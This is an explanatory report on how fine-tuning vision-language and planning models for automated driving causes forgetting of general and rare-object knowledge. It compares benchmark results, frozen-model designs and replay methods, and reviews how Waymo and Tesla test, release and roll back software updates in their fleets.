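Suppose a scene contains an overturned truck, some debris and a cyclist. The base model's description clearly names the truck and the cyclist and hints at the debris, which counts as half, so its recall is 2.5/3, or 0.83. The fine-tuned model's description names the truck and hints at the cyclist, for a recall of 1.5/3, or 0.50. The retention rate is 0.50/0.83, or 60%. This rate directly compares the fine-tuned model with the base model, unlike the retention measure that Burgon and colleagues proposed for medical devices.

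### What the driving models lost

Mao and colleagues compared published driving models with the general models their developers had started from. Scores are out of 100, and retention rates are as printed in the paper.

| Driving model | Base model | Object recall | Retention rate | Traffic questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RecogDrive-8B | InternVL3-8B | 55.2 → 41.3 | 74% | 42.4 → 45.5 |
| RecogDrive-2B | InternVL3-2B | 50.8 → 36.1 | 71% | 31.5 → 42.2 |
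| ImpromptuVLA-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.7 → 32.2 | 67.5% | 31.0 → 46.3 |
| ImpromptuVLA-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 36.8 → 25.2 | 68.4% | 28.7 → 33.0 |
| Mini-Intern (BDD-X data) | InternVL2-4B | 37.1 → 19.8 | 53.5% | 30.0 → 33.8 |
| Mini-Intern (DriveLM data) | InternVL2-4B | 37.1 → 13.3 | 35.9% | 30.0 → 33.1 |
| SafeAuto (DriveLM data) | Video-LLaVA | 19.1 → 8.3 | 41.8% | 25.2 → 10.2 |
| SafeAuto (BDD-X data) | Video-LLaVA | 19.1 → 6.1 | 31.5% | 25.2 → 20.1 |
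| WiseAD | MobileVLM-V2-1.7B | 19.7 → 5.2 | 30% | 19.5 → 19.8 |

Object recall fell in all nine models, while scores on traffic questions rose in seven. Some of the improvement may come from familiarity, because part of the traffic test comes from LingoQA, a data set that RecogDrive's developers had used for training.

Some of the printed rates don't match the recalls. For WiseAD, 5.2 divided by 19.7 is 26%, not 30%. For the SafeAuto model trained on DriveLM, the recalls give 43%, not 41.8%. The other rates agree to within about a point, so these errors don't change the overall pattern.

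### Varied data and LoRA

Mao and colleagues conclude that varied training data reduce forgetting. The four models fine-tuned on a single data set kept between 31.5% and 53.5% of their object recall, while RecogDrive, fine-tuned on 13 data sets, kept more than 70%. But these models also differ in base model, size and training method, and WiseAD, whose training drew on three data sets, kept the least of all.

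Comparisons between models with the same base give less support to the conclusion that varied training data helps. When Mao and colleagues fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on their own 15-source collection, it kept 64.3%. ImpromptuVLA-3B, which its developers fully fine-tuned from the same base on eight sources, kept 68.4%. InternVL2-4B kept 43.2% after LoRA training on the 15 sources, which falls between the results for the two Mini-Intern models trained on only one source each. Variety may still help, but these results don't isolate its effect.

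The paper also states that LoRA retains more knowledge than full fine-tuning. Its results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B hardly support that.

| Training | Object recall | Retention rate | Traffic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 36.8 | does not apply | 28.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 23.6 | 64.3% | 35.4 |
| LoRA | 23.8 | 64.6% | 22.3 |

Full fine-tuning and LoRA reduced recall by almost the same amount, but only full fine-tuning improved the model's answers to traffic questions. LoRA made them worse than before fine-tuning. In Kalajdzievski's experiments, models that learned less also forgot less, but here the model learned less with LoRA and still forgot about as much.

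LoRA's retention rate also varied widely across six base models, from 43.2% to 71%, and scores on traffic questions fell in four of the six. Mao and colleagues' remedy, which keeps the base model frozen, had a retention rate of 79% on Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

### Missing an object or not mentioning it

A drop in object recall doesn't prove that a model recognizes fewer objects. The models chose what to mention, so a model that learned to give shorter answers would score lower even if its perception were unchanged. Fine-tuning can easily change how a model answers. For example, *VLM-AutoDrive* (2026) reports that training only on multiple-choice driving questions made a model worse at open-ended tasks such as captioning.

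In an example from the supplement to *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, InternVL3-8B listed seven items in a picture of a wet street, including a speed limit sign, yellow bollards, and the surrounding plants and fences. The fine-tuned RecogDrive named four: the speed limit sign, a pedestrian sign, the wet road, and the parked cars on both sides, which the base model had left out. It is hard to tell whether RecogDrive failed to recognise the bollards or learned that parked cars matter more to a driver. The recall score also favours long lists, because it doesn't penalise naming objects that aren't there.

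In a more worrying example, a small dog is in the middle of the road, but RecogDrive reported no immediate hazards or obstructions, and ImpromptuVLA found no obstacles. The supplement doesn't show the base models' answers for this picture, so fine-tuning may not have caused these errors. In another, WiseAD described cattle as vehicles, which a preference for short answers can't explain.

Asking a model directly whether an object is present is a better test of its perception. *From Foundation VLM to Versatile Driving VLM* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports results for RecogDrive-8B and its base model on one such test, POPE, and on four other general tests.

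| Test | InternVL3-8B | RecogDrive-8B |
|---|---|---|
| POPE: is this object in the picture? | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| OCRBench: reading text in images | 82.9 | 61.5 |
| MMStar: varied questions about images | 60.3 | 21.2 |
| ScienceQA: school science | 87.9 | 24.2 |
| MMMU: university subjects | 61.2 | 7.6 |

RecogDrive-8B's recall of noteworthy objects fell by a quarter, but it became slightly better at saying whether an object was present, as measured by the POPE benchmark. This suggests that much of the fall in recall came from the model leaving out objects it could still recognize. But the result may not hold for a distant dog or a rock on the road, because POPE tests common objects in everyday photographs.

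Lost knowledge alone also can't explain RecogDrive's score of 7.6 on MMMU, because most of the questions are multiple-choice and guessing would score more than 20. The model was probably giving answers in a form that the marking program couldn't use, which would make part of this loss spurious forgetting. *AutoMoT* (2026) likewise found that training on driving data largely spared basic recognition but damaged more complex reasoning.

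However, fine-tuning sometimes weakens recognition too. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned another general model, InternVL3.5-4B, on driving questions and depth measurements. Its POPE score fell from 81.2 to 67.1 (guessing scores about 50), and its average over the five general tests fell from 73.6 to 21.8.

Wu and colleagues then repeated the training with a penalty on KL divergence from a frozen copy of the original model, computed on driving-scene descriptions that the original model had written. This brought the POPE score back to 80.9 and the five-test average to 73.2. The planning score also rose, from 86.4 to 89.1, so preserving the model's general abilities did not hurt its planning in this experiment.

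The Qwen team limited forgetting in Qwen-Drive-1.0 by adding general images and text, which made up about 31% of the training mix for the main stage of fine-tuning. The model's average score on ten tests of knowledge, reasoning and recognition stayed within one point of the base model's. These tests don't measure recall of rare objects on roads, so they can't show whether the model would do well on Fidelity Driving Bench.

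### Closed questions about driving scenes

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses 7,285 closed questions about real driving scenes to test whether a model understands which things affect the car. For example, a green light may be the reason the car is moving, a pedestrian beside the crossing could soon affect it, and a parked van may have no influence.

Chembu and colleagues compared four driving models with general models built on the same language models. The driving models scored 2.3 to 33.7 points lower. Two of them shared a Qwen3-VL-8B base but differed by 9 points, so the loss depends heavily on how developers adapt the model. Chembu and colleagues attribute the difference to the rewards used in reinforcement learning, and say that rewarding correct answers separately from the planned path did the least damage. The two models also differ in design, so the rewards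 may not explain the whole gap.

The driving models tended to treat conspicuous but irrelevant objects as affecting the car, while the general models more often treated relevant objects as unimportant. This doesn't fit the explanation that fine-tuned models simply ignore what is around them.

Answer format also affects these results, because Chembu and colleagues counted as wrong any answer their program couldn't read. Alpamayo-1.5, the driving model with the largest loss, scored 36.9%, below the 45.8% expected from guessing. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* warns that the same model's low score on a different driving test may reflect trouble with instructions and input formats rather than weak reasoning.

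Researchers could test this more decisively by asking the base model and the fine-tuned model about each rare object directly, for example "Is there a dog on the road?" They would include similar pictures without the object and accept answers in any form. If the fine-tuned model answered correctly after leaving the dog out of its description, it had detected the dog but failed to mention it. If it answered wrongly, retraining it a little on other objects could help show whether the ability was still there, a method Zheng and colleagues used with invented biographies.

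### How reliable the scoring is

The published scores on Fidelity Driving Bench come from a single language model, Qwen3-Max. A related Qwen model had drafted the lists of noteworthy objects. To check for bias, Mao and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 score the driving models. All three judges ranked the driving models in nearly the same order.

This check makes it unlikely that one judge's preferences produced the ranking. But judges can rank the models in the same order and still differ on how much each one lost, and the paper prints only the Qwen scores. All three judges also used the same object lists. The lists don't obviously favour Qwen models, since InternVL3-8B had the highest recall of any base model.

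The lists mix things of different importance. For one rainy scene, they include a person in an orange raincoat who seems to be directing traffic, a large utility truck, some recycling bins and the rainy street. A model's score drops as much for omitting the bins as for omitting the person, so a retention rate of 74% doesn't show whether the missing quarter is people and animals or street furniture. Separate recall scores for objects that a car could hit would be more useful for judging safety.

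### From descriptions to driving

Fidelity Driving Bench grades what models write, not how they drive. Mao and colleagues connect the two with one example of an unsafe planned path, which they blame on forgetting. RecogDrive planned the path after overlooking curbs and rocks that its base model had recognised. A single chosen example can't show how often this happens, or whether the model would have planned a safe path if it had mentioned the rocks.

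A driving model's words may not control the path it plans. In *More Than Meets the Eye*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 50,000 examples of real driving, each with written reasoning and a planned path. When they trained versions without the written reasoning, planning scores barely changed, but leaving out the car's speed, past movement and route lowered the scores sharply. A version that received no images and wrote no reasoning planned at least as well as the full version.

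A model that doesn't mention a dog might therefore still steer around it. But a good planning score is weak evidence that the model noticed the dog if a model without a camera can score just as well. Chembu and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.1) across their 13 models between accuracy on the questions and error in the predicted path. To find out whether forgetting makes a car less safe, developers need driving tests in which a rare object requires the car to brake or steer.

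### Forgetting in motion prediction and perception

Forgetting is easier to measure when a model predicts positions instead of writing descriptions. In *H2C*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a network that predicts where a vehicle will be three seconds later. They trained it on recordings from eight sites in the United States, China and Germany, one site at a time. The sites included intersections, roundabouts and motorway merges.

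The network predicted six possible positions for each vehicle. The miss rate is the share of these predictions that fell outside an area around the true position. This area extended 1 metre to each side and 1 to 2 metres forward and back, depending on speed. The distance error is the distance from the true position to the closest of the six predictions. The table gives averages over all eight sites at the end of training.

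| Training | Miss rate | Distance error |
|---|---|---|
| One site at a time | 32.5% | 2.35 m |
| One site at a time, with replay (H2C) | 5.1% | 0.91 m |
| All sites together | 4.1% | 0.84 m |

The network's performance at the first site, an American intersection, declined quickly. Its miss rate there was 21.6% after training on that site, 28.5% after training on an American roundabout, and 50.4% after training on a Chinese one.

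Forgetting didn't always increase with the number of sites. The average miss rate was 29.4% after five sites, 19.8% after seven and 32.5% after eight. The seventh site was an intersection without traffic lights, like the first, so training on it may have refreshed some earlier skills. The eighth was a motorway merge.

With five sites, replay had a lower miss rate than training on all the data together (3.7% against 6.3%). The joint result isn't a true upper limit, because joint training used each example only once, while replay repeated some of them. Replay also reduced the growth in distance error by about 1.3 metres on average. Lin and colleagues give this average as 5.26 metres, but that figure is the sum over four experiments.

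*Complementary Learning System Empowers Online Continual Learning of Vehicle Motion Forecasting* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used the same recordings and reduced forgetting by up to 74% with another form of replay. Most of the researchers worked on both studies, so this isn't independent confirmation. The network in the eight-site study was a specialised predictor, not a foundation model. Because the sites differed in both country and road layout, the results don't show how much a network forgets when only the city changes.

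Models that interpret camera images can forget in the same way. Khan, Ganeriwala and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt, But Don't Forget*, found that fine-tuning a lane-detection model on a new data set could cause severe forgetting of the old one, even though the task was the same. *MILE* (2026) describes an experiment in which models learned to label the parts of a road scene by day, then in fog, rain and snow, and finally at night. Plain fine-tuning caused the most forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation reduced the forgetting but did not eliminate it, and it made the new conditions harder to learn.

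## Adding driving skill while leaving the pre-trained model unchanged

A developer can try to give a car both driving skill and general knowledge by freezing a pre-trained model and training new parts around it. The benefit depends on how the new parts use the frozen model. If a later update retrains the new parts, they can lose some of what they learned earlier.

### How AutoMoT works

*AutoMoT* describes a driving system with two networks. A frozen vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, interprets recent images from several cameras. A separate action network, with about 1.6 billion weights trained from scratch on driving data, chooses manoeuvres for the next three seconds and plans the path. The action network also receives the latest camera image and an overhead view built from laser measurements.

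Attention connects the two networks. It is the operation that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, use to combine information from different parts of their input. In each layer:

1. The scene model computes two lists of numbers for each piece of its input: a key, which indicates what kind of information the piece holds, and a value, which carries the information.
2. The action network computes keys and values for its own input and places them alongside the scene model's.
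3. The action network also computes queries, which indicate what information it needs, and compares them with all the keys.
4. It averages the values, giving the most weight to those whose keys match best, and uses the result in its next layer.

Information flows only from the scene model to the action network, so driving training can't change the scene model's answers to questions.

This arrangement also lets the networks run at different rates. The action network can reuse the scene model's stored keys and values for several steps while it takes in new camera images. On a desktop graphics card, the scene model takes 80 milliseconds and the action network takes 37. Running both for every plan allows 8.5 plans a second, while reusing the stored results allows 27, not counting the time needed to refresh them. When the stored results were one second old, the average error in the planned path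 rose only from 0.322 to 0.324 metres.

### What fine-tuning did to the scene model

To check whether freezing was worthwhile, AutoMoT compares the frozen scene model, given suitable instructions, with a copy fine-tuned on driving questions.

| Test | Subject | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingoQA | Driving scenes | 67.0 | 67.2 |
| OmniDrive | What would happen if the car took another path | 18.2 | 67.8 |
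| ScienceQA | School science | 88.6 | 87.8 |
| FigureQA | Charts | 97.6 | 91.2 |
| TallyQA | Counting objects | 81.4 | 52.4 |
| InfographicVQA | Infographics | 89.3 | 50.2 |
| VizWiz | Blind people's questions about photos | 75.6 | 50.2 |

The paper lists the training data as LingoQA and CODA-LM in one place, and as LingoQA and the OmniDrive questions about alternative paths in another. If the model trained on OmniDrive, its gain of almost 50 points came from training on the same kind of question. If it trained on CODA-LM instead, it learned to answer a kind of question it hadn't trained on, which would be more impressive. OmniDrive is more likely, because the paper reports testing the fine-tuned model on held-out parts of both training sets, and the results include no CODA-LM score.

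A loss on infographics is weak evidence about driving, although cars do have to interpret signs that combine words, numbers and arrows, and counting objects is even closer to what a driver does. Some of the loss could also come from a change in how the model answers rather than from lost ability, because the three tests with the steepest falls call for a number or a phrase, while ScienceQA and FigureQA offer a fixed choice of answers. The paper doesn't report how the car drives with the fine-tuned scene model, which would be the most direct test of whether the losses matter.

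### How well AutoMoT drives

AutoMoT succeeded in 70.0% of the simulated driving scenarios in Bench2Drive, or 74.1% with an extra network that refines the path. SimLingo, which uses a fine-tuned vision-language model, succeeded in 67.3%. Freezing the scene model therefore didn't prevent good driving. However, TransFuser++, which has no vision-language model, also reached 67.3%, so it is unclear how much the frozen model's general knowledge contributed.

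AutoMoT tests this contribution by replacing the pre-trained scene model with one that has random starting weights and training the whole system to plan. On recorded drives, the average path error rose from 0.32 to 0.36 metres. The paper calls this drop in performance substantial, but a planner can do about as well without camera images, as in the experiments by Song and colleagues. A planner that uses only the car's own movement has an error of 0.35 metres on the same data. Collision rates separate these systems better, at 0.07% for AutoMoT and 0.37% for the planner without images, but the paper doesn't report a collision rate for the version with random starting weights.

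Neither test shows whether the frozen model's knowledge of rare objects affects the path. The action network learned only from driving data. If those data contained no cows, the network may never have learned to brake when the scene model's internal values indicate a cow.

### The Drive Expert Adapter

Mao and colleagues, who built Fidelity Driving Bench, also froze the base model, but their additions change how it processes a scene. Their Drive Expert Adapter has two parts:

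- Learned prompts are lists of numbers that training adjusts. The software finds the prompts most relevant to a question and places them in front of it.
- Expert modules are small sets of LoRA matrices meant for different conditions, such as busy junctions or bad weather. A small network decides how much each module contributes, using the prompt and features of the scene such as visibility and traffic density.

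They tested the adapter on Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

| Training | Object recall | Retention rate | Traffic questions | Scene description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 36.8 | does not apply | 28.7 | 56.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 23.6 | 64.3% | 35.4 | 54.7 |
| Expert modules only | 27.4 | 74.4% | 35.0 | 57.7 |
| Expert modules and learned prompts | 29.0 | 79.0% | 41.0 | 58.8 |

The full adapter forgot less and learned more than full fine-tuning. When trained on another developer's data set, ImpromptuVLA, it retained 76.0% of recall, compared with 68.4% for ImpromptuVLA's own fully fine-tuned model with the same base.

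The model still lost a fifth of its object recall, although none of its original weights changed. If a frozen layer multiplies its input *x* by a matrix *W*, a LoRA module changes the output from *Wx* to *Wx* + *BAx*, where *B* and *A* are the added matrices. *W* stays the same, but the next layer receives different numbers, which affects the rest of the network. Learned prompts have a similar effect because they change the input.

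Freezing a pre-trained model's weights guarantees unchanged answers only if the software can switch the added modules off, as in the chest CT model UNICON, or if those modules never feed back into the frozen model, as in AutoMoT. Switching them off is little help in a car, which needs its driving modules whenever it drives, including when it meets something unusual, such as a cow on the road.

Some of the lost recall may again be due to the model not mentioning objects it recognised. Its scene descriptions scored slightly higher than the base model's, even though its answers as a whole left out more of the listed objects.

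### Decisions about rare objects

Testing what the car should do avoids the problem of omitted objects. In *CoLT-Drive*, Tang, Cui and colleagues (2026) inserted 50 kinds of obstacle into images of 29 road scenes, producing 3,536 test images. For each image, a model had to choose one action for speed and one for steering, such as "slow down" and "keep lane". Reviewers had decided which pairs of actions were acceptable.

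The researchers, who work at NVIDIA, trained Qwen3-VL-2B on about 200,000 samples of ordinary driving. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

| Training | Ordinary driving | Rare objects |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 12.4% | 50.3% |
| LoRA | 58.3% | 32.4% |
| Blend of original and LoRA-trained weights | 55.9% | 53.0% |
| Blend, then frozen with several LoRA modules | 52.8% | 60.8% |

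LoRA training made the model far better at ordinary driving but cut its score on rare objects by more than a third. In images where an obstacle blocked the whole road and the surrounding traffic was left in place, the share of correct decisions fell from 38.3% to 16.9%. These results are better evidence than those from the infographics test that fine-tuning can damage knowledge a driver needs.

The researchers' remedy, in the last row, raised the score above the base model's, but it didn't help in every category. On images with surrounding traffic, correct decisions rose from 36.2% to 82.5% for living things, but fell from 30.0% to 22.2% for non-living obstacles and from 91.0% to 83.7% for harmless distractions. The model answered "slow down" for 84.7% of all the test images. Slowing down is acceptable for many obstacles, so part of the improvement may come from caution toward anything unusual.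 The model was less cautious in ordinary driving, where it chose to keep its speed in 48.3% of the samples.

On 75 real photographs of unusual situations, the remedy scored 61.3%, the base model 49.3% and the LoRA-trained model 30.7%. The models ranked in the same order on the images with inserted objects, which suggests that the ranking there did not depend on the objects looking artificial. Tang and colleagues caution that decisions about single images are not evidence of safety on the road.

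### Forgetting in the added parts

As in the white blood cell experiments, parts added to a frozen model can forget when a developer retrains them, for instance to handle a new kind of traffic.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), who include some of the AutoMoT researchers, tested this with two path planners in *ContinualDrive*. They updated each planner on seven groups of recorded driving scenarios, one group at a time, then ran it in 20-second simulations. In some versions, they froze the planner and trained only small extra layers called adapters. They trained the same set of adapters in every update, whereas each adapter in the biomedical text benchmark served one task.

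The table shows results for Diffusion Planner, one of the planners, on 56 scenarios. It passed 48 of them before the updates. The driving score ranges from 0 to 1.

| Update method | Driving score | Passed before, failed after | Failed before, passed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original planner) | 0.823 | does not apply | does not apply |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.538 | 14 | 3 |
| Frozen planner with adapters | 0.318 | 28 | 2 |
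| Frozen planner with adapters and replay | 0.828 | 1 | 2 |

The adapters contained fewer than 1% as many weights as the planner, yet training them did more damage than full fine-tuning. Most of the damage came from training on one group of scenarios, labelled "stationary", which was last in the order. When the researchers reversed the order, later updates largely repaired the damage and the final score was 0.776. A developer who released the model right after training on the "stationary" group would still have released a damaged planner, even if later training might have repaired it.

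The score of the other planner, PlanTF, fell less with adapters (from 0.528 to 0.378) than with full fine-tuning (to 0.258). Freezing most of a planner therefore does not reliably protect it by itself.

Replay helped both planners, but the results were less favourable in a larger test of 630 scenarios, where Diffusion Planner scored 0.820 with replay, compared with 0.851 before the updates. Training on all seven groups together didn't raise the planners' driving scores above their original levels either, so forgetting alone can't explain why the updates brought no improvement.

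These planners have only 2 and 6 million weights and receive the positions of objects instead of camera images. Li and colleagues also say that the collapse of Diffusion Planner might depend on their training recipe, which left out a form of weight averaging used for the original version. The results show that frozen designs can fail badly, but they don't show how often a large driving model with a frozen design would do so.

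### Robot policies that forget little

Results are more encouraging for vision-language-action models, which are large robot models built by training a vision-language model to produce movements. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained such models on a sequence of simulated robot-arm tasks, using LoRA and reinforcement learning without reusing old data. Success rates on earlier tasks fell by less than 2 percentage points on average, and retention remained high over a sequence of 30 tasks.

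On one set of tasks, average success rose from about 57% to 81.2%, close to the 85.8% reached by training on all the tasks together. Success on tasks left out of training also rose, from 51.5% to 57.1%, so the model kept some of its general skill.

All three ingredients mattered. Average forgetting on this set was 0.3 points with the full recipe, 78.7 points when supervised fine-tuning replaced reinforcement learning, and 40.9 points without LoRA. A much smaller network forgot 11.4 points, but its final success rate was only 13.1%, so it had little left to forget. The version without LoRA ended at 7.3%, far below where it started, which suggests that its training had broken down more generally.

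Hu and colleagues suggest that a large model has more room to learn without disturbing old abilities. They tested this by calculating

*E* = Σ *f*ᵢ*g*ᵢ² / Σ *g*ᵢ²

where *g*ᵢ is the new task's gradient for weight *i*, and *f*ᵢ is that weight's Fisher information for the earlier training, scaled so that the largest value is 1. A high *E* means that new training pushes hardest on weights that mattered before. It averaged 0.02 in the large model and 0.16 in the small one. This fits their explanation, but the two models differ in more than size.

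Most driving models learn at least partly by imitating recorded drives, which is supervised training. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) is closer to this, because its robot models also learned from recorded demonstrations. Their resistance to forgetting depends on replay. The table shows the average loss in success rate on earlier tasks. The figures without replay come from two of the four sets of tasks.

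| Old data kept for replay | Large pre-trained models | Small models trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −2 to 3 points | 13 to 25 points |
| 2% | About 10 to 20 points | About 40 to 50 points |
| None | 56 to 76 points | not reported |

Elastic weight consolidation barely helped the large models, but much of their knowledge survived. With only 0.2% of the old data for replay, one large model, Pi0, lost most of its earlier skills, then regained them with retraining that took 6% to 11% of the original training time. This retraining used all the old data for the task, so the quick recovery is more a sign of surviving knowledge than a practical repair.

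Replay also protects only what the stored data contain. Developers of automated driving can replay old recordings to preserve a model's handling of lane changes and junctions, but if the model learned about cows from ordinary photographs, driving recordings without cows won't refresh that knowledge. The robot studies mainly measured tasks that researchers had identified and could retest.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always preserve driving skill either. In *MindDrive* (2025), a vision-language-action model drove best after two rounds of reinforcement learning in simulation. After more rounds, its success rate fell from 55.1% to 45.1%. The researchers blame catastrophic forgetting, but they also describe the model as overfitting to recent experience, and it is hard to tell the two apart from a falling score alone. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) reports that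 forgetting is still common when developers adapt driving models to new regions, and that developers lack clear criteria for choosing between further fine-tuning and full retraining.

Companies do some of this research, but their papers don't show how they update cars on the road. Two of AutoMoT's researchers work at Xiaomi EV, which makes electric cars, and according to the paper, running models of this size on current in-car computers is still demanding. NVIDIA's researchers chose a model with 2 billion weights for the same reason. A version four times larger, without fine-tuning, made acceptable decisions for 65.5% of their rare-object images, more than the small model did even with their remedy.

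## New software versions in vehicles already on the road

Companies disclose more about how they update cars in safety documents and recall reports than in research papers. These documents cover whole driving systems, which combine neural networks with ordinary code, maps and people who advise the cars remotely. An update can change any of these parts, so if a car drives worse afterwards, forgetting is only one possible cause.

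### From training to the fleet

A new version typically reaches the road in six steps:

1. Engineers train the networks on the company's computers, using recordings of earlier driving.
2. They run the candidate version in simulation, including reconstructions of events that cars have recorded on the road.
3. Test drivers take it onto closed courses and public roads.
4. Managers review the results and decide whether to release it.
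5. The company sends it to the vehicles over a wireless connection (an over-the-air update), often to a small part of the fleet first.
6. Staff watch how the fleet performs. If they find a fault, they can send out a correction, restore the previous version (a rollback) or limit where and when the cars drive.

Engineers can replay recorded events to test the old and new versions in the same situations, much as they would test versions of a diagnostic model on a fixed set of X-rays. But other road users, unlike X-rays, react to what the car does. For example, a recorded car may have braked, and the driver behind it braked too. If the new version doesn't brake, the recording can't show what that driver would have done, so the simulator has to predict it. The more the new version's behaviour differs from the old one's, the more the result depends on the simulator's assumptions about other road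 users.

Training takes place before release, and the cars appear to run locked models. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, operates driverless taxis in several American cities. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company approves a release. Reviews happen at discrete points, and each approves a specific configuration of hardware and software. A car that adjusted its own weights while driving would soon differ from the approved configuration. *Safe to Deploy* (Waymo, 2025), a public summary of Waymo's release guidelines, calls the driving system "constantly learning" but also describes a review before any major change reaches the road. Tesla's recall reports also identify its driving software by numbered releases. Neither company describes cars that change their own weights in use.

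Engineers can look for forgetting before they release a new version. If they miss any, every car that installs that version has the same weakness.

### How Waymo approves a release

At Waymo, each test method has an owner, a specialist who reports on the candidate version and recommends targets. A steering committee of senior technical staff and managers reviews these reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board then approves the targets and the release. Waymo sets or reconfirms the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to lower them after a disappointing result.

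The reviewers use twelve criteria. Six of them deal mainly with how the car drives:

| Criterion | What Waymo examines | What it compares the result with |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Conflicts that other road users start | A reference driver, such as a model of an alert, unimpaired person |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles, by severity | Human drivers and earlier releases |
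| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slowing and stranded cars | Target rates |
| Rules of the road | Obedience to traffic law | Minimum scores and targets |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and others | Targets that depend on the setting |
| High-severity events | Situations that could cause serious injury | Requirements for coverage and performance |

The other six cover hazard analysis, cybersecurity, whether the system meets its written requirements, investigating bugs, tracking known risks, and monitoring on the road.

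Only one of the published criteria, predicted collision risk, explicitly calls for a comparison with earlier releases. Waymo's reviewers also check data from earlier versions for trends and regressions, and they receive a report that tracks a set of performance measures from one release to the next. Favarò and colleagues describe this report as informative and don't count it among the formal criteria.

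Comparing a new version with human drivers can't show whether it has lost any ability the old version had. Suppose people have four collisions of some kind per million miles, the old version has one and the new version has two. The new version has half as many of these collisions as people do, but twice as many as the old version. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes two principles for judging a new system. Under "positive risk balance", it must cause fewer injuries and deaths than a state-of-the-art car with a human driver. Under a French principle known as GAMAB, roughly "at least as good overall", it must do better than existing or previous systems. Applying GAMAB could reveal the doubling, but because the comparison is overall, a new version could still pass if it got worse in one rare situation and improved in others.

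Waymo's collision-avoidance test has a similar weakness on a smaller scale. Testers sort situations into groups, each with its own minimum score, and score each group as a whole. A gain in one situation can therefore offset a loss in another in the same group, and the published criteria don't require testers to count the situations that the new version handles worse than the old one.

Favarò and colleagues published no numerical targets, arguing that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. Outsiders therefore can't tell how large a loss would block a release. The final judgement is partly qualitative because Waymo has no formula for combining the twelve results. No criterion automatically outranks the others, but a single event can stop a deployment, and Favarò and colleagues write that this has happened.

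When the Safety Board approves a version, it also decides how to introduce it. It can exclude conditions such as dense fog, install the version in stages, cap the total distance the fleet may drive, and divide that distance among cities. The caps limit how much harm an undetected fault can do. During the first stages, staff check whether the cars perform as the tests predicted. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes this approach.

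Everyone in this process works for Waymo. A separate team writes the company's safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe, and another reviewer checks it for bias. Favarò and colleagues also caution that meeting the criteria doesn't by itself establish that a system is safe.

### Tesla's withdrawal of Full Self-Driving Beta 10.3

Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system, and the person at the wheel remains responsible. Late on 23 October 2021, Tesla sent version 10.3 of the test release to a limited group of owners with early access. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), which Tesla filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes what followed.

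On Sunday morning, owners began to report false collision warnings and sudden automatic braking. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On affected cars, it switched off the warnings and automatic emergency braking, restored the closest earlier version available, or did both. By that evening, its engineers could reproduce the fault and had written a fix. They tested it overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. Claims Journal (2021) identifies the corrected version as 10.3.1.

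Tesla traced the fault to communication between two computer chips. The chips could lose contact when a car woke from either of two standby modes in which one chip slept to save power. The neural networks that processed video on that chip then ran less consistently and sometimes calculated negative velocities for other vehicles, which could trigger a warning or the brakes.

Tesla states that the update introduced the fault, so this was a regression. But the explanation doesn't involve training. Even with unchanged weights, the car could have calculated the wrong velocities if the chips lost contact. To a driver, this would have looked just like forgetting, because a car that used to judge the traffic around it correctly had stopped doing so.

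Tesla could respond quickly partly because the fault was easy to notice. Cars wake from standby every day, and a driver feels sudden braking at once. Tesla counted 39 reports from the 11,728 recalled vehicles that were or might be related to the fault, and knew of no crashes or injuries. If an update made a car's software lose the ability to recognise an overturned truck, the car might drive normally for months before anyone found out.

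The response also had drawbacks. Tesla had switched off emergency braking for some owners, who went without it until they received the new version. And testers can confirm in one night that a known fault is gone, but it's much harder to confirm in that time that the correction has broken nothing else.

### How Waymo's cars began passing school buses

American drivers generally must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, and stay stopped while children get on or off. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a school bus and then drove on too soon. Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles.

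The cars already had a feature designed to keep them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. Waymo dates the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025, which it deployed broadly in mid-September. That release changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the system could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move the car out of the way.

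The first event that Waymo later linked to the fault occurred on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then passed a bus whose stop arm was still out. The company's monitoring detected it. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next scheduled release. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, starting more than six weeks after the first known event.

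By then, Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault, all for events between 25 September and 14 November. It reported no collisions. When NHTSA opened an investigation in October, it noted that Waymo's system was driving about two million miles a week. At that rate, there was roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. A staged release would be unlikely to reveal a fault this rare unless the early cars drove a great deal near school buses.

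#### Whether earlier versions behaved correctly

Waymo says that earlier software already had the feature for priority vehicles, but that the behaviour "only manifested" with the August release. If so, the update caused a regression.

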